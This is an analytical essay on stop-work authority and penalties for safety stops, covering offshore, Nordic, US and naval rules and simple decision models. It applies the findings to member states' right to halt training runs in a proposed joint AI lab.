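# Stop-work authority and andon cords as evidence on penalizing safety stops

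## What a protected safety stop is, and why penalties are in question

Stop-work authority is a rule that lets any worker halt a task they believe is dangerous, without asking permission. Employers in construction, oil and gas, nuclear power and other hazardous industries use it, usually with a promise not to punish anyone who invokes it. Toyota's factories use a similar system, the andon cord, which is a cord or button on the assembly line that calls for help and stops the line if nobody solves the problem in time. Both rest on the judgment that unnecessary stops do less harm than hazards that workers are afraid to interrupt.

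In a recent case in Watonga, Oklahoma, an inspector on a natural gas pipeline believed that the crew was installing it in breach of federal regulations. The inspector invoked stop-work authority, halted the installation and contacted an independent testing company to check. The inspector's employer, Legacy Energy and Distribution, later confirmed that the concerns were valid. It then fired the inspector, alleging a failure to follow the chain of command and to complete a probationary period. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, found the firing unlawful and ordered Legacy to reinstate the inspector and pay more than $35,000 in back wages, interest and damages (*Department of Labor finds New Mexico company wrongfully fired inspector*, 2026).

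Stop-work authority exists so that a worker can skip the chain of command when there is no time for it, which makes the complaint about the chain odd. But the worker can only stop the work, not decide when it restarts. On US offshore platforms, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* lets anyone halt dangerous work, and the person with final authority over the facility decides when it resumes. Since someone else controls how long the stop lasts, a worker with a bad motive cannot gain much by stopping.

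### Retaliation and the chilling effect

Retaliation is any penalty imposed on someone for stopping work or raising a concern. Dismissal is the plainest form, but being given a worse shift also counts. Safety regulators worry at least as much about the effect on coworkers as about the harm to the person penalized. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned in *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) that workers who believe a colleague has suffered for raising a concern may keep their own concerns to themselves. This is usually called a chilling effect. For safety stops, it means that people don't make some justified stops because they fear a penalty.

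The effect depends on what workers believe, so it can exist in a workplace where no offense has been proven. In 2000 the NRC completed an investigation at MURR, a research reactor. The investigators identified no specific violation of NRC requirements, but they confirmed that staff were reluctant to take safety concerns to management for fear of retaliation. The NRC had also accepted in 1996 that some concerns are trivial or mistaken, and it still wanted employees to feel free to raise them.

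Sailors on the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers have an unusually firm promise that they won't be penalized for safety stops. Researchers treat these carriers as a standard example of a high-reliability organization, one that runs hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea*, reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has both the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations when circumstances call for it. Superiors may later review and criticize the decision, but the sailor "will not be penalized for being wrong" and is often publicly congratulated for being right. This separation of review from punishment matters for any scheme meant to examine stops without deterring them.

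The research cannot show that the no-penalty rule explains the carriers' remarkable safety record. When the researchers were aboard USS Enterprise in April 1987, the ship made its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million settings of the arresting gear, and according to the ship's records, no wrong setting had ever caused the loss of an aircraft. But Roberts concedes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that most studies in this field begin by choosing organizations that researchers already think are, or should be, highly reliable. Carriers also train constantly and cross-check almost everything. Without a comparison group of carriers that punished mistaken halts, the rule is one of many possible explanations.

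### Justified, false, pretextual and missed stops

Whether a penalty does harm depends on which stops it prevents. A stop is justified if the hazard was real. A stop is false if the worker acted in good faith but the hazard did not exist. A pretextual stop cites safety but serves another purpose, such as gaining bargaining leverage or delaying a rival. A missed stop occurs when work continues although the hazard is real and someone has good grounds to halt.

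| | Hazard was real | Hazard was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stopped work in good faith | Justified stop | False stop |
| Someone stopped work for another purpose | Pretextual stop that happens to prevent harm | Pretextual stop |
| Work continued | Missed stop, if there were grounds to halt | Normal work |

Calling a stop "false" does not criticize the worker who made it. A welder who smells gas and halts a job has done the right thing, even if the smell turns out to come from a passing truck. A false stop differs from a pretextual one in the worker's reason for stopping, which is hard to inspect. NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, tells its staff to stop work when they believe "in good faith (i.e., a reasonable person would agree)" that they are in imminent danger and cannot remove it at once. The words in parentheses replace the question of motive with one about evidence,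 which an outsider has some hope of answering.

Whether a stop was reasonable is an imperfect test of whether it was honest. Someone looking for an excuse can wait for one that looks reasonable, and an honest worker can fail the test. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, a trade magazine article, discusses workers who halt a job because they are uncomfortable at height or in a confined space. The employer may investigate and conclude that the site is safe, but the worker may still be afraid. Eric Bertolet, a corporate safety manager, recommends moving the person to other tasks. Under that approach, a stop that fails the reasonableness test leads to reassignment rather than punishment, although a transfer to worse work could easily feel like punishment.

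### Why a count of stops cannot reveal overuse

People who run a production line or a drilling rig ask whether workers stop work too often. Overuse here means that false or pretextual stops do more harm than the additional justified stops do good, so a high number of stops is not overuse in itself.

In a hypothetical example, three sites each have 100 occasions a year when a real hazard gives somebody good grounds to stop work, and nobody stops work on a pretext.

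| Site | Total stops | Justified | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| South | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| East | 120 | 15 | 105 | 85 |

South misses four out of five hazards, and North does far better than East on every measure, but a manager who sees only the total number of stops will think South is the best disciplined and North and East are identical. Even East may not be stopping too often. Suppose each stop costs $5,000 in lost production and each missed hazard costs $100,000 on average. East's 120 stops then cost $600,000 and its 15 justified ones saved $1.5 million, so the site comes out ahead even though 105 of the stops were false. If a missed hazard costs only $20,000, the same 15 stops saved $300,000 and East is stopping too much. Whether East overuses stops therefore depends on how bad the hazards are, which the manager can't learn from the total.

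Real counts are even harder to interpret because the number of hazards also varies from place to place. Bertolet argues in Safety+Health that frequent use of stop-work authority points to a larger problem in the workplace, since employers should not be assigning unsafe work. But Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors, apparently because their staff were more open about them. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of a 1999 paper by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, cites that finding alongside the story of a sailor whose superiors commended him for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft. Error reports are not stops, but a high count of stops can likewise come from dangerous work, candid people, or people who stop too readily.

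The records also show false stops and the production they lost, but a missed stop goes unrecorded unless an accident follows, and most missed stops probably do not lead to one. Anyone who judges a stop-work rule by its log will therefore see most of what the rule costs in lost production, but little of the safety that would be lost under a stricter rule. The log also includes pretextual stops, recorded under whatever safety reason the person gave at the time.

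Surveys give a rough idea of the missed stops that logs leave out. The RAD Group, a consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries, nearly all at workplaces with a stop-work policy. According to Safety+Health, over 60 percent answered that on noticing a hazard they would neither step in nor say anything. The figure is a weak measurement because it records what people expect they would do and comes from a firm that advises companies on such matters. Still, it suggests that workers can miss many stops even when they have a written right to stop. Fear of punishment was only part of the explanation. Some workers worried about being ostracized, and experts the magazine interviewed also mentioned peer pressure, reluctance to contradict a supervisor, and the assumption that someone else would deal with it. The chilling effect includes only the missed stops caused by fear of a penalty, so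 removing the penalty would not prevent the others.

### The question for a joint AI lab

The same problem arises, with much larger stakes, in proposals for a joint AI lab, a frontier AI project (one that builds the most capable systems of its day) owned and governed by several states. The lab's main activity would be the training run, in which large data centers spend weeks or months producing a new model. Suppose each member has a halt right, the power to stop a training run without the others' consent. The others may then fear that a member will cite safety to gain time for its own national program, or to extract a better share of the lab's benefits in return for letting the run continue. One obvious remedy is to penalize the state that halts, perhaps through a fine, a loss of votes or reduced access to the finished model.

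Published plans already include parts of this arrangement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give leaders of all founding members access to data-center kill switches, mainly to guard against the United States taking over the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) would let technical staff as well as leaders trigger emergency pauses in a project under the US government alone. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a shared technical body order an emergency pause.

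The argument for penalties starts with the fact that all the partners share the losses from a halt, while the state that called it keeps any strategic gain. The hardware sits idle at everyone's expense, and the whole lab may lose ground to outside competitors. Evidence about the dangers of a half-trained model is often ambiguous, so a state that wants a safety reason to halt can probably find one. A penalty would discourage some halts called on a pretext. It might also persuade suspicious partners to grant a halt right at all, and a right that carries a penalty may be better than none.

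But a state has to decide whether to halt before it knows whether the hazard is real. The prospect of a penalty for being wrong therefore discourages halts made in honest doubt as well as bluffs. A state that was right to halt may never be able to prove it, because stopping a training run early does not show what the finished model would have done. A needless halt wastes time and money, whereas failing to halt could lead to loss of control over AI systems more powerful than humans, which Hastings-Woodhouse argues would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. Roberts similarly lists reluctance to learn by trial and error among the marks of a high-reliability organization, because the first error may leave no chance to try again.

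The effect of a penalty depends on what triggers it. It could apply to every halt, only to halts where inspectors find no hazard, or only to halts proven to be in bad faith. The last option threatens honest states least, provided they trust whoever judges the proof. The rule for restarting also matters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that even a single global project would have to decide when further restrictions begin and end. If the state that halts a run can also keep it halted, its power is closer to a veto than to the pipeline inspector's authority, and it will be more tempted to use that power for leverage.

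### Evidence about workers, and a question about states

No one has observed how states behave under a halt right in a shared AI lab, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Legal rules show what legislators and regulators thought a person needs before daring to stop, but they do not prove that anyone relies on those protections. Theory can predict when a penalty should change a decision. Experiments can isolate the effect of a penalty, though usually with small stakes. Toyota's line records and official counts of stops and work refusals (cases where workers decline a task they believe to be dangerous) cover real workplaces, but the counts have the problems described above. Field studies and accident investigations are the best source on missed stops. The closest parallel to the AI question is the conduct of states that had to raise an alarm that would harm their own interests, which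 is also the only evidence here not mainly about individual workers.

That mismatch gives reasons both for and against penalties. A worker depends on the employer for a living, and losing a job can outweigh almost anything the worker stands to gain from a stop. A state in a joint lab is one of the owners and could absorb a fine that would ruin a person, which suggests that penalties might deter states less from stopping work over safety concerns. A state could also gain a good deal from a well-timed delay, so pretextual halts are a more serious worry with states than with pipeline workers. But if its partners punish it unfairly, there may be no equivalent of OSHA with the power to reverse the punishment.

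A state also acts through people, some of whom have careers to protect. An engineer who noticed something alarming in a training run would probably have to persuade superiors, and they in turn a minister, before the state used its halt right. Any of these people could hold the warning back for fear of a penalty. Rochlin and colleagues saw a similar gap in the Navy, which let its lowest-ranking sailors suspend flight operations but, as an institution, was reluctant to admit that a unit was not ready until matters were "far into the red zone".

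## Rules that protect people who stop work

Protection for people who stop work ranges from a customary promise on an aircraft carrier's flight deck to statutes with damages clauses. The rules differ on who may stop work, how sure that person must be, who decides when work resumes and who pays for the lost time. They are good evidence of what legislators and regulators chose, and sometimes of why, but not of whether people stopped dangerous work more often as a result.

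### The US offshore rule

Companies that run oil and gas facilities on the US outer continental shelf must have a stop-work procedure, and section 250.1930 of the Code of Federal Regulations specifies its contents. Everyone who works there, including contractors, must have the power and the duty to halt or decline a task that poses an imminent risk or danger, "without fear of reprisal". The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, so a worker may halt a job that threatens only the sea. Anyone who receives a stop-work order must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that it stops in an orderly and safe way.

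Work may resume once the person with what the rule calls "ultimate work authority" finds that the danger does not exist or no longer exists. The decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. The words "does not exist" cover a false stop, where there was no danger to begin with. The rule sets no consequence for the person who raised the alarm.

The stop-work section does not define reprisal or mention good faith. Read literally, the authority applies when a danger "exists", which might seem to exclude a worker who was mistaken about the danger, although the phrase "could reasonably be expected" suggests that such a worker is covered. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore regulator, enforces the rules against the operator and can issue notices of noncompliance, impose fines or start proceedings to disqualify a company. But the section contains no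 procedure for a worker who lost a job over a stop to get it back, so that worker would have to look to other laws.

BSEE explained its choices in the Federal Register (2013), three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Some commenters wanted stop-work programs to remain voluntary, noting that in past accidents people had hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. That fear seems a better argument for stronger protection than for voluntary programs, and BSEE replied that a mandatory program was necessary. Others thought the immediate supervisor of a task should decide when it restarts. BSEE kept the decision with the holder of ultimate work authority, who is responsible for the safety of the whole facility. This also takes the decision away from the supervisor whose task was interrupted.

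The commenters' most substantial objection was that the threshold for stopping work was too low. Nearly everything on a drilling rig is somewhat dangerous, they argued, so the authority should cover only risks that are "significant" as well as imminent. BSEE agreed about the danger but declined to add the word because it thought significance too difficult to quantify. It left operators to determine which activities and risks their programs need to address. This avoids an argument over definitions during an emergency, but it gives some discretion over scope to the operators, who lose money when work stops.

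Another commenter asked for an independent, anonymous survey at least every three years to find out whether companies had made work stoppage and similar rights part of how they operate. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for possible future rules. The adopted rule requires records of stop-work training and of decisions to restart work, but neither would show when someone should have stopped work and didn't.

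### Halts pending an inspector's decision in Norway and Sweden

Norway and Sweden give a stronger power to stop work, but only to safety representatives, who are workers chosen to act for their colleagues on safety. Swedish workplaces with five or more regular employees must have at least one representative, and a local union normally appoints them.

The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work* explains section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act. A safety representative who considers that employees' life or health is in immediate danger, and that the danger cannot be averted by other means, may halt the work until the Authority decides whether it can continue. The representative must report the halt and the reason for it to the employer without delay, and is not liable for any loss the halt causes the firm.

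The Norwegian test is whether the representative "considers" that there is a danger, even if a reasonable person would disagree. The halt may likewise go only as far as the representative thinks necessary to avert the danger. On paper, then, a representative who honestly misjudges a scaffold owes the firm nothing for the money it loses. The immunity covers only halts made under the section, so it presumably excludes someone who never believed there was a danger, though the firm would have to show what the representative had really thought.

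Norway's offshore industry has a slightly different procedure. Under *Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*, a regulation published by Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, the delegate demands that the person responsible for an operation halt it. The operator can propose alternative measures, but the operation must stop immediately if the delegate does not accept them.

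Sweden has stricter conditions for stopping work. Under chapter 6, section 7 of the Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977), a representative may stop work if it poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health and the representative cannot get an immediate remedy from the employer. The conditions are looser for people who work alone. A representative may stop their work if safety considerations require it and the employer offers no immediate remedy. A representative may also stop work that violates an official prohibition already in force. These rules also cover temporary staff.

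The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes what happens next:

1. The representative tells the employer that work is suspended and why, and keeps a written record.
2. If the employer agrees about the danger, it fixes the problem, preferably together with the representative. Work resumes when the representative agrees that it is safe, and nobody needs to contact the authority.
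3. If the employer disagrees, it calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace on the same or the following day and sometimes decides by telephone.
4. The authority either prohibits the work or lets the employer resume it immediately. Either side can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

The duty to call sensibly falls on the employer, which is losing money and so has good reason to call. A firm that thinks a stop is unfounded can usually have an inspector there by the next day, so a false stop should in most cases halt the affected work for a day or two. Step 2 gives the representative a say over the restart, which an American offshore worker lacks, but only where the employer has accepted that the danger was real.

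Under the statute, a representative is not liable for any loss resulting from a suspension under section 7, whichever of the three grounds applies. The Government of Sweden's official Swedish text contains the same clause. The authority's guidance does not cover who pays for the lost production. Other sections of the Act deal with less direct retaliation. Nobody may hinder representatives in their duties, and employers may not give them worse conditions because of their appointment. When the appointment ends, the employee must get conditions equivalent to those of someone who had never held it. Anyone who breaks these rules owes compensation, which can cover non-economic harm. A representative has four months to give notice of a claim.

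Swedish representatives are also not liable for failing to stop work. *Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, a guide to representatives' rights from the Swedish trade union confederation LO, cites a 2001 Labour Court ruling that a representative who should have stopped dangerous work but didn't owes no damages. The US offshore rule describes stopping work as a responsibility. A duty may help a nervous worker, who can tell an angry supervisor that the rules left no choice, but it may also expose someone who hesitated to blame after an accident. Sweden's lawmakers avoided that problem by making the stop a right, so a representative owes no damages for stopping work by mistake or for failing to stop it.

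### The American right to refuse

Federal law gives most American workers much narrower protection. In limited circumstances, they may refuse to do a dangerous task themselves, but they cannot stop anyone else from doing it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall, Secretary of Labor* (1980).

Whirlpool's appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, had a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto it. Several had fallen partly through, one had fallen all the way and survived, and on June 28, 1974, another fell to his death. The company then forbade workers to step on the screen or its supporting frame. Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the conditions were unsafe and asked the plant's safety director how to contact OSHA. He gave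 them the details but said they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing". The next night their foreman ordered them onto a section of the old screen, apparently in breach of the company's own directive. They refused, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands.

The Secretary of Labor relied on a regulation that protects workers who refuse dangerous work, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act allowed it. To be protected, a worker must refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative, and a reasonable person in the same situation would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury. There must also be too little time to remove the danger through the usual channels, such as an inspection. Where possible, the worker must have asked the employer to correct the danger. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous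 Work* also advises workers to stay at the worksite until the employer orders them to leave.

Whirlpool argued that Congress had already rejected this kind of power. An earlier bill would have let workers stay away from certain toxic substances without losing pay, which opponents called "strike with pay". Two bills would have let Labor Department officials close a dangerous workplace, for up to five days under the House bill and up to 72 hours under the one reported to the Senate. Congress dropped all of these provisions. Representative Dominick Daniels, who sponsored the House bill, said business groups had "great fears about the potential for abuse", although there was no documentation for them. He thought a court could issue an emergency order within minutes instead.

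The Court upheld the regulation largely because the right it gave workers was so limited. They could avoid a danger to themselves, but could not order the employer to correct it or clear other people out of the area. Workers who relied on the regulation also risked discharge or a reprimand if a court later found that their refusal had been unreasonable or in bad faith. The regulation is therefore designed to allow penalties for some false stops. An honest worker whose fear turns out to be groundless is protected only if a court finds that the fear was reasonable.

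Deemer and Cornwell had a very strong case. A man had died twelve days before their refusal, and the trial court found that their fear was genuine and the danger real. It still took more than five and a half years to establish that the law protected them, and the Court left open whether they should get their six hours' pay. A worker with weaker evidence and only a few minutes to decide whether to defy a foreman could hardly be confident of the outcome.

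The procedure is also strict. A worker who suffers retaliation for a refusal has 30 days to complain to OSHA under section 11(c) of the Act. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* (2019) lists a "but-for" standard of proof, meaning the evidence must show that the employer would not have acted as it did without the refusal. It lists no "kick-out" provision, which some other whistleblower laws include so that a worker can take the case to court if the agency is slow.

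Some occupations have wider rights. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, truck drivers may refuse to drive when driving would break a federal safety rule, or when they reasonably fear serious injury to themselves or the public, provided they have first asked the employer to correct the problem. Railroad and transit workers may refuse to authorize the use of hazardous track or equipment if the danger is imminent. This right comes close to stop-work authority, because refusing to approve a stretch of track can hold up everyone who needs it.

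### Nuclear employees and carrier crews

The rule for employees of US nuclear plants, section 50.7 of the federal energy regulations, mainly protects people who speak up. Congress added the underlying protection in 1978, and an information notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of reporting possible violations to the agency. According to the NRC, the workplace notice that employers had to post from 1993 also listed refusing to engage in an unlawful practice, as long as the employee had told the employer it was illegal. A mechanic can therefore refuse to take part in an illegal repair, but the section does not by itself let the mechanic stop the repair.

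Employees who believe their employer has punished them for raising a concern have 180 days to start a case at the Department of Labor, six times as long as under section 11(c). The protection does not cover someone who deliberately causes a safety violation without direction from the employer, and it does not prevent discipline for legitimate reasons (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Employees therefore have less reason to raise a concern just to protect themselves from a bad performance review.

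In July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still listed Section 50.7 in the contents of *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, but its wording may change. A presidential order required the NRC to overhaul its rules, and officials expected to finish by November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

Sailors on the flight deck have the broadest authority to stop work and the fewest legal rules behind it. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, explain that sailors can suspend flight operations because events can move too fast for an appeal through the chain of command. The Navy gives this authority to young, largely inexperienced crews, almost all of whom leave the ship within about forty months. The researchers described what they saw and heard on board.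 They cited no regulation for the practice, and they thought the carriers' operating rules in general were only partly written down. They also did not find the practice throughout the ship. In a footnote, Roberts observes that similar rules would also help on the navigation bridge, which is run more formally and traditionally.

### The rules compared

The table lists the main provisions. It also shows where a text doesn't address a point, because an employer and a worker could later disagree about that point.

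| | US offshore | Norway | Sweden | US right to refuse | US nuclear employees | Carrier flight deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may stop** | All personnel, including contractors | Safety representative | Safety representative | An employee, for that employee's own task | An employee may refuse unlawful work, but gets no power to stop others | Anyone on deck, including the lowest rank |
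| **Required belief** | Imminent danger that could reasonably be expected to kill, seriously injure or significantly harm the environment | Representative considers life or health in immediate danger, with no other remedy | Immediate and serious danger, with no immediate remedy from the employer; looser for lone work | Good-faith fear of death or serious injury that a reasonable person would share | A possible violation, for a report; an illegality already pointed out to the employer, for a refusal | "Proper circumstances", with no further definition |
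| **Scope** | The dangerous work, or the worker's own task | As much as the representative considers necessary | The dangerous work, lone work, or work in breach of a prohibition | Own task only | Own part in the unlawful practice | Flight operations |
| **Who reviews, and how fast** | Holder of ultimate work authority, on site; no deadline | Labour Inspection Authority; no deadline in the section | Work Environment Authority, normally on site the same or next day | OSHA and the courts, after the event; can take years | Department of Labor, after a complaint | Superiors, afterwards |
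| **Who bears the cost** | Silent; the operator bears the delay in practice | The firm | The firm | Employer loses the work; employee may lose pay | Silent | The Navy |
| **After a false stop** | Work resumes; no sanction in the rule | Work resumes; no liability for losses | Work resumes; no liability for losses | Protection if the fear was reasonable; otherwise possible dismissal | Reports of possible violations still count | Possible criticism, but no penalty |
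| **What forfeits protection** | Silent | Silent, but immunity covers only halts under the section | Silent, but immunity covers only suspensions under the section | Bad faith, unreasonable fear, not asking the employer when possible, or complaining after 30 days | Deliberately causing a violation without the employer's direction, or complaining after 180 days | Silent |

Every rule that lets people stop other people's work also protects them from penalties for an honest mistake, at least as written. The rules limit abuse instead by requiring a grave danger, confining the stop to the dangerous work, and letting someone other than the person who ordered the stop end it. A representative with a grudge might idle a crane until an inspector arrived, but could not keep a building site closed until the employer improved its pay offer.

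Fast review and independent review are hard to combine. The offshore reviewer is already on the platform, but is chosen by the operator and is responsible for keeping the facility running. The Nordic inspectors have no stake in the firm's output, but they have to travel. Sweden's authority is independent and reasonably quick. This is probably why its law can excuse representatives from the cost of a stop, which would seem reckless if an inspector took six months to arrive.

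The right to refuse breaks the pattern, since the people with the least power to disrupt production face the greatest personal risk for refusing. One explanation is that Congress had rejected quick official shutdowns. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger can recommend that the Secretary ask a court for an order, but cannot close the plant. Without a prompt ruling to end a bad refusal, discouraging such refusals depends more on the threat of later punishment. This is an inference from the structure of the law, and the simpler explanation may be that employers lobbied hard against anything stronger.

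A state's right to halt work in a joint AI lab would resemble the Nordic power, because it would stop everyone's work and not just the state's own share. If the lab copied the Nordic protections, the state would owe its partners nothing for the idle data centers, and an independent body would decide when training resumed. That decision could be slow, because experts might argue for months over ambiguous warning signs in a half-trained model, whereas an inspector can often tell within the hour whether a scaffold is safe. A state with a bad motive could use those months to delay training without compensating its partners, who could fairly ask for some other safeguard.

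They could borrow other parts of these rules before turning to fines. The right could cover only the training run in question. Partners that dispute a halt could be responsible for calling in the reviewer, as Swedish employers are, and the reviewer could be on site from the start of the run, like the person with final authority on an oil platform. These changes would reduce the time spent finding a reviewer and giving them the evidence, though they wouldn't settle a scientific disagreement about the model.

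## How a penalty changes the decision to stop

Suppose a crane operator hears a grinding noise from the hoist, which could be a failing brake or nothing. Halting the lift takes time and may lose some goodwill, while carrying on with a failing brake could drop the load. How worried the operator must be before halting makes sense depends on how bad each mistake would be. A penalty for stopping makes an unnecessary halt worse, so it raises the level of worry needed to justify halting. A small model shows by how much.

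### The threshold for stopping

Let p be the operator's estimate of the chance that the hazard is real, h the harm to the operator if work continues and the hazard is real, and c the operator's own loss from stopping. Continuing leads to an average loss of ph. Stopping leads to a loss of c whether or not the hazard is real, assuming that it prevents the harm entirely. Without a penalty, the operator should stop when ph exceeds c, or when p exceeds c/h. If h is 100 and c is 5, in the same unit, the threshold is 5 percent.

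Such a low threshold produces many false stops. Someone who stops when the chance of a hazard is exactly 5 percent will find no hazard 19 times out of 20, but will have been right to stop every time. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same rule to explain why panic, vomiting and other bodily defenses so often occur when there is no threat. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, it is worth fleeing from any noise with more than a 1 percent chance of being a lion, even though nearly all such noises are something else.

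Now add a penalty F. Let a be the chance that reviewers impose it when the hazard was not real, and b the chance that they impose it when the hazard was real. The new threshold takes four steps:

1. Carrying on still costs ph.
2. Stopping costs c plus the expected penalty, which is pbF for the case where the hazard is real and (1 − p)aF for the case where it is not.
3. The operator should therefore stop when ph > c + pbF + (1 − p)aF. Moving the terms with p to the left gives p(h + (a − b)F) > c + aF.
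4. Dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

p > (c + aF) / (h + (a − b)F)

The division is valid as long as the bracket is positive. This is always the case if reviewers penalize false stops at least as often as justified ones.

The penalty is meant to deter someone like a subcontractor who has fallen behind schedule and would gain 15 from a delay. Stopping work on a pretext costs the subcontractor 5, leaving a profit of 10. If reviewers catch such stops with probability 0.6 and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty is 12, which is more than that profit. The penalty deters the subcontractor only in combination with the ordinary cost of stopping, because 12 alone is less than the gain of 15.

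The same penalty's effect on the crane operator depends on how accurately the reviewers judge stops. Suppose they cannot tell an honest mistake from a pretext, so a is also 0.6, and they penalize some justified stops, so b is 0.2. The threshold becomes 17/108, or 15.7 percent. An operator who sees a 10 percent chance that the brake is failing would have stopped without the penalty but now keeps working. If the reviewers rarely penalize good-faith stops, with a at 0.05 and b at 0.01, the threshold is about 6 percent. The penalty still deters the subcontractor if the reviewers still catch 60 percent of pretexts.

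Promising never to penalize people who turn out to be right sets b to zero, but if a stays at 0.6, the threshold only falls from 15.7 to 15.2 percent. People who stop at these odds expect to be wrong most of the time, so they care mainly about what happens to them when they are wrong. Protecting anyone who acts on a reasonable belief, as the US right to refuse does, helps more because it lowers a.

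### From a higher threshold to missed stops

The formula gives the threshold but not how many hazards fall below it. For that we need signal detection theory. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory using eye pressure and glaucoma. Diseased eyes tend to have higher pressure than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so any cutoff will miss some disease and flag some healthy eyes. A doctor who moves the cutoff to reduce one error increases the other, and can reduce both only with better evidence.

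In an illustration of breast cancer screening, a radiologist who acts on a 5 percent chance of cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold by three percentage points, to 2 percent, raises those numbers to 95 cancers and 50 healthy women.

Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the best cutoff in 1954. It equals the odds against the condition, multiplied by what is at stake when the condition is absent and divided by what is at stake when it is present. Without a penalty, the crane operator loses 5 by stopping falsely and saves 95 by stopping justifiably, which is the harm of 100 minus the 5 lost by stopping. A penalty of 20 from undiscerning reviewers raises the loss to 17 and lowers the saving to 91, and each change means the operator needs stronger evidence before halting. With these new figures,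 the 1954 formula gives the same threshold as the algebra above.

The table applies this to 10,000 hypothetical occasions, 100 of which involve a real hazard. It assumes that how alarming the evidence looks follows one bell curve for real hazards and another of equal width for harmless signs, with the average for real hazards two standard deviations higher.

| | Threshold | Justified stops, out of 100 | False stops, out of 9,900 | Does the pretext pay? |
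|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5% | 57 | about 340 | Yes |
| Penalty of 20, reviewers cannot tell error from pretext | 15.7% | 32 | about 70 | No |
| Penalty of 20, reviewers penalize almost only bad faith | 6% | 53 | about 270 | No |

With undiscerning reviewers, the penalty eliminates most of the false stops and 25 of the 57 justified ones. If each missed hazard causes a loss of 100 and each stop a loss of 5, total losses rise by about 1,000. To offset this, the penalty would have to prevent around 200 pretextual stops with a loss of 5 each, or 20 with a loss of 50 each. With discerning reviewers, total losses rise by only about 30, so preventing one pretextual stop with a loss of 50 would justify the penalty. The quality of review therefore matters far more than whether there is a penalty. The numbers are invented, and real reviewers will rarely know their own error rates.

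### Stoppers who ignore other people's losses

So far the operator has weighed the full harm of an accident and the full cost of a stop. In practice, the person who stops work often bears only part of each. Suppose the total harm is still 100 but only a tenth of it falls on the operator, because the people under the load belong to another crew. If the operator cares only about personal losses, h is 10 and the threshold is 50 percent even without a penalty. Adding the penalty of 20 with undiscerning reviewers raises it to 94 percent. Such an operator needs a reward for stopping or a stronger sense of duty. A bonus of 90 for each justified stop would bring the threshold back to 5 percent.

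The opposite distortion arises when an operator ignores the costs that a stop puts on others. If a stop costs the operator 5 and everyone else 25, the right threshold is 30 percent, but a selfish operator who feels the full harm of an accident will stop at 5 percent. A flat charge of 25 on every stop, justified or not, would raise that operator's threshold to 30 percent. The charge would be a price rather than a punishment, since it implies no wrongdoing and doesn't require reviewers to judge motives.

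The two distortions can also cancel out. Someone who feels a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the cost has the same threshold as someone who feels all of both. Whether a charge would help depends on which share is smaller. A rig worker whose own life is in danger feels most of the harm and little of the lost production, so may stop too readily. The same worker may be too slow to stop work when a leak threatens only the sea.

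### Mistaken penalties in law and economics

Economists who study courts have worked on a similar problem, where fear of being wrongly punished discourages useful behavior. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow imagines that some people have a chance to do something harmful, others have a chance to do something harmless and useful, and a tribunal sometimes confuses the two. People do the useful act only if their gain from it exceeds the penalty they expect to receive by mistake. If the tribunal demands stronger evidence, it deters fewer harmful acts but also discourages fewer useful ones.

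In Kaplow's model, the best standard of proof depends on how harmful the bad acts are, how common opportunities for useful acts are, and how many people of each kind are close to changing their minds. The familiar courtroom test of whether guilt is more likely than not ignores almost all of this. On an ordinary worksite, honest stops are probably much more common than pretextual ones, which is a reason to require strong proof of bad faith. The model also understates the harm from deterring safety stops, because it assumes that only the person who would have acted loses when a useful act doesn't happen, while much of the value of a justified stop goes to other people.

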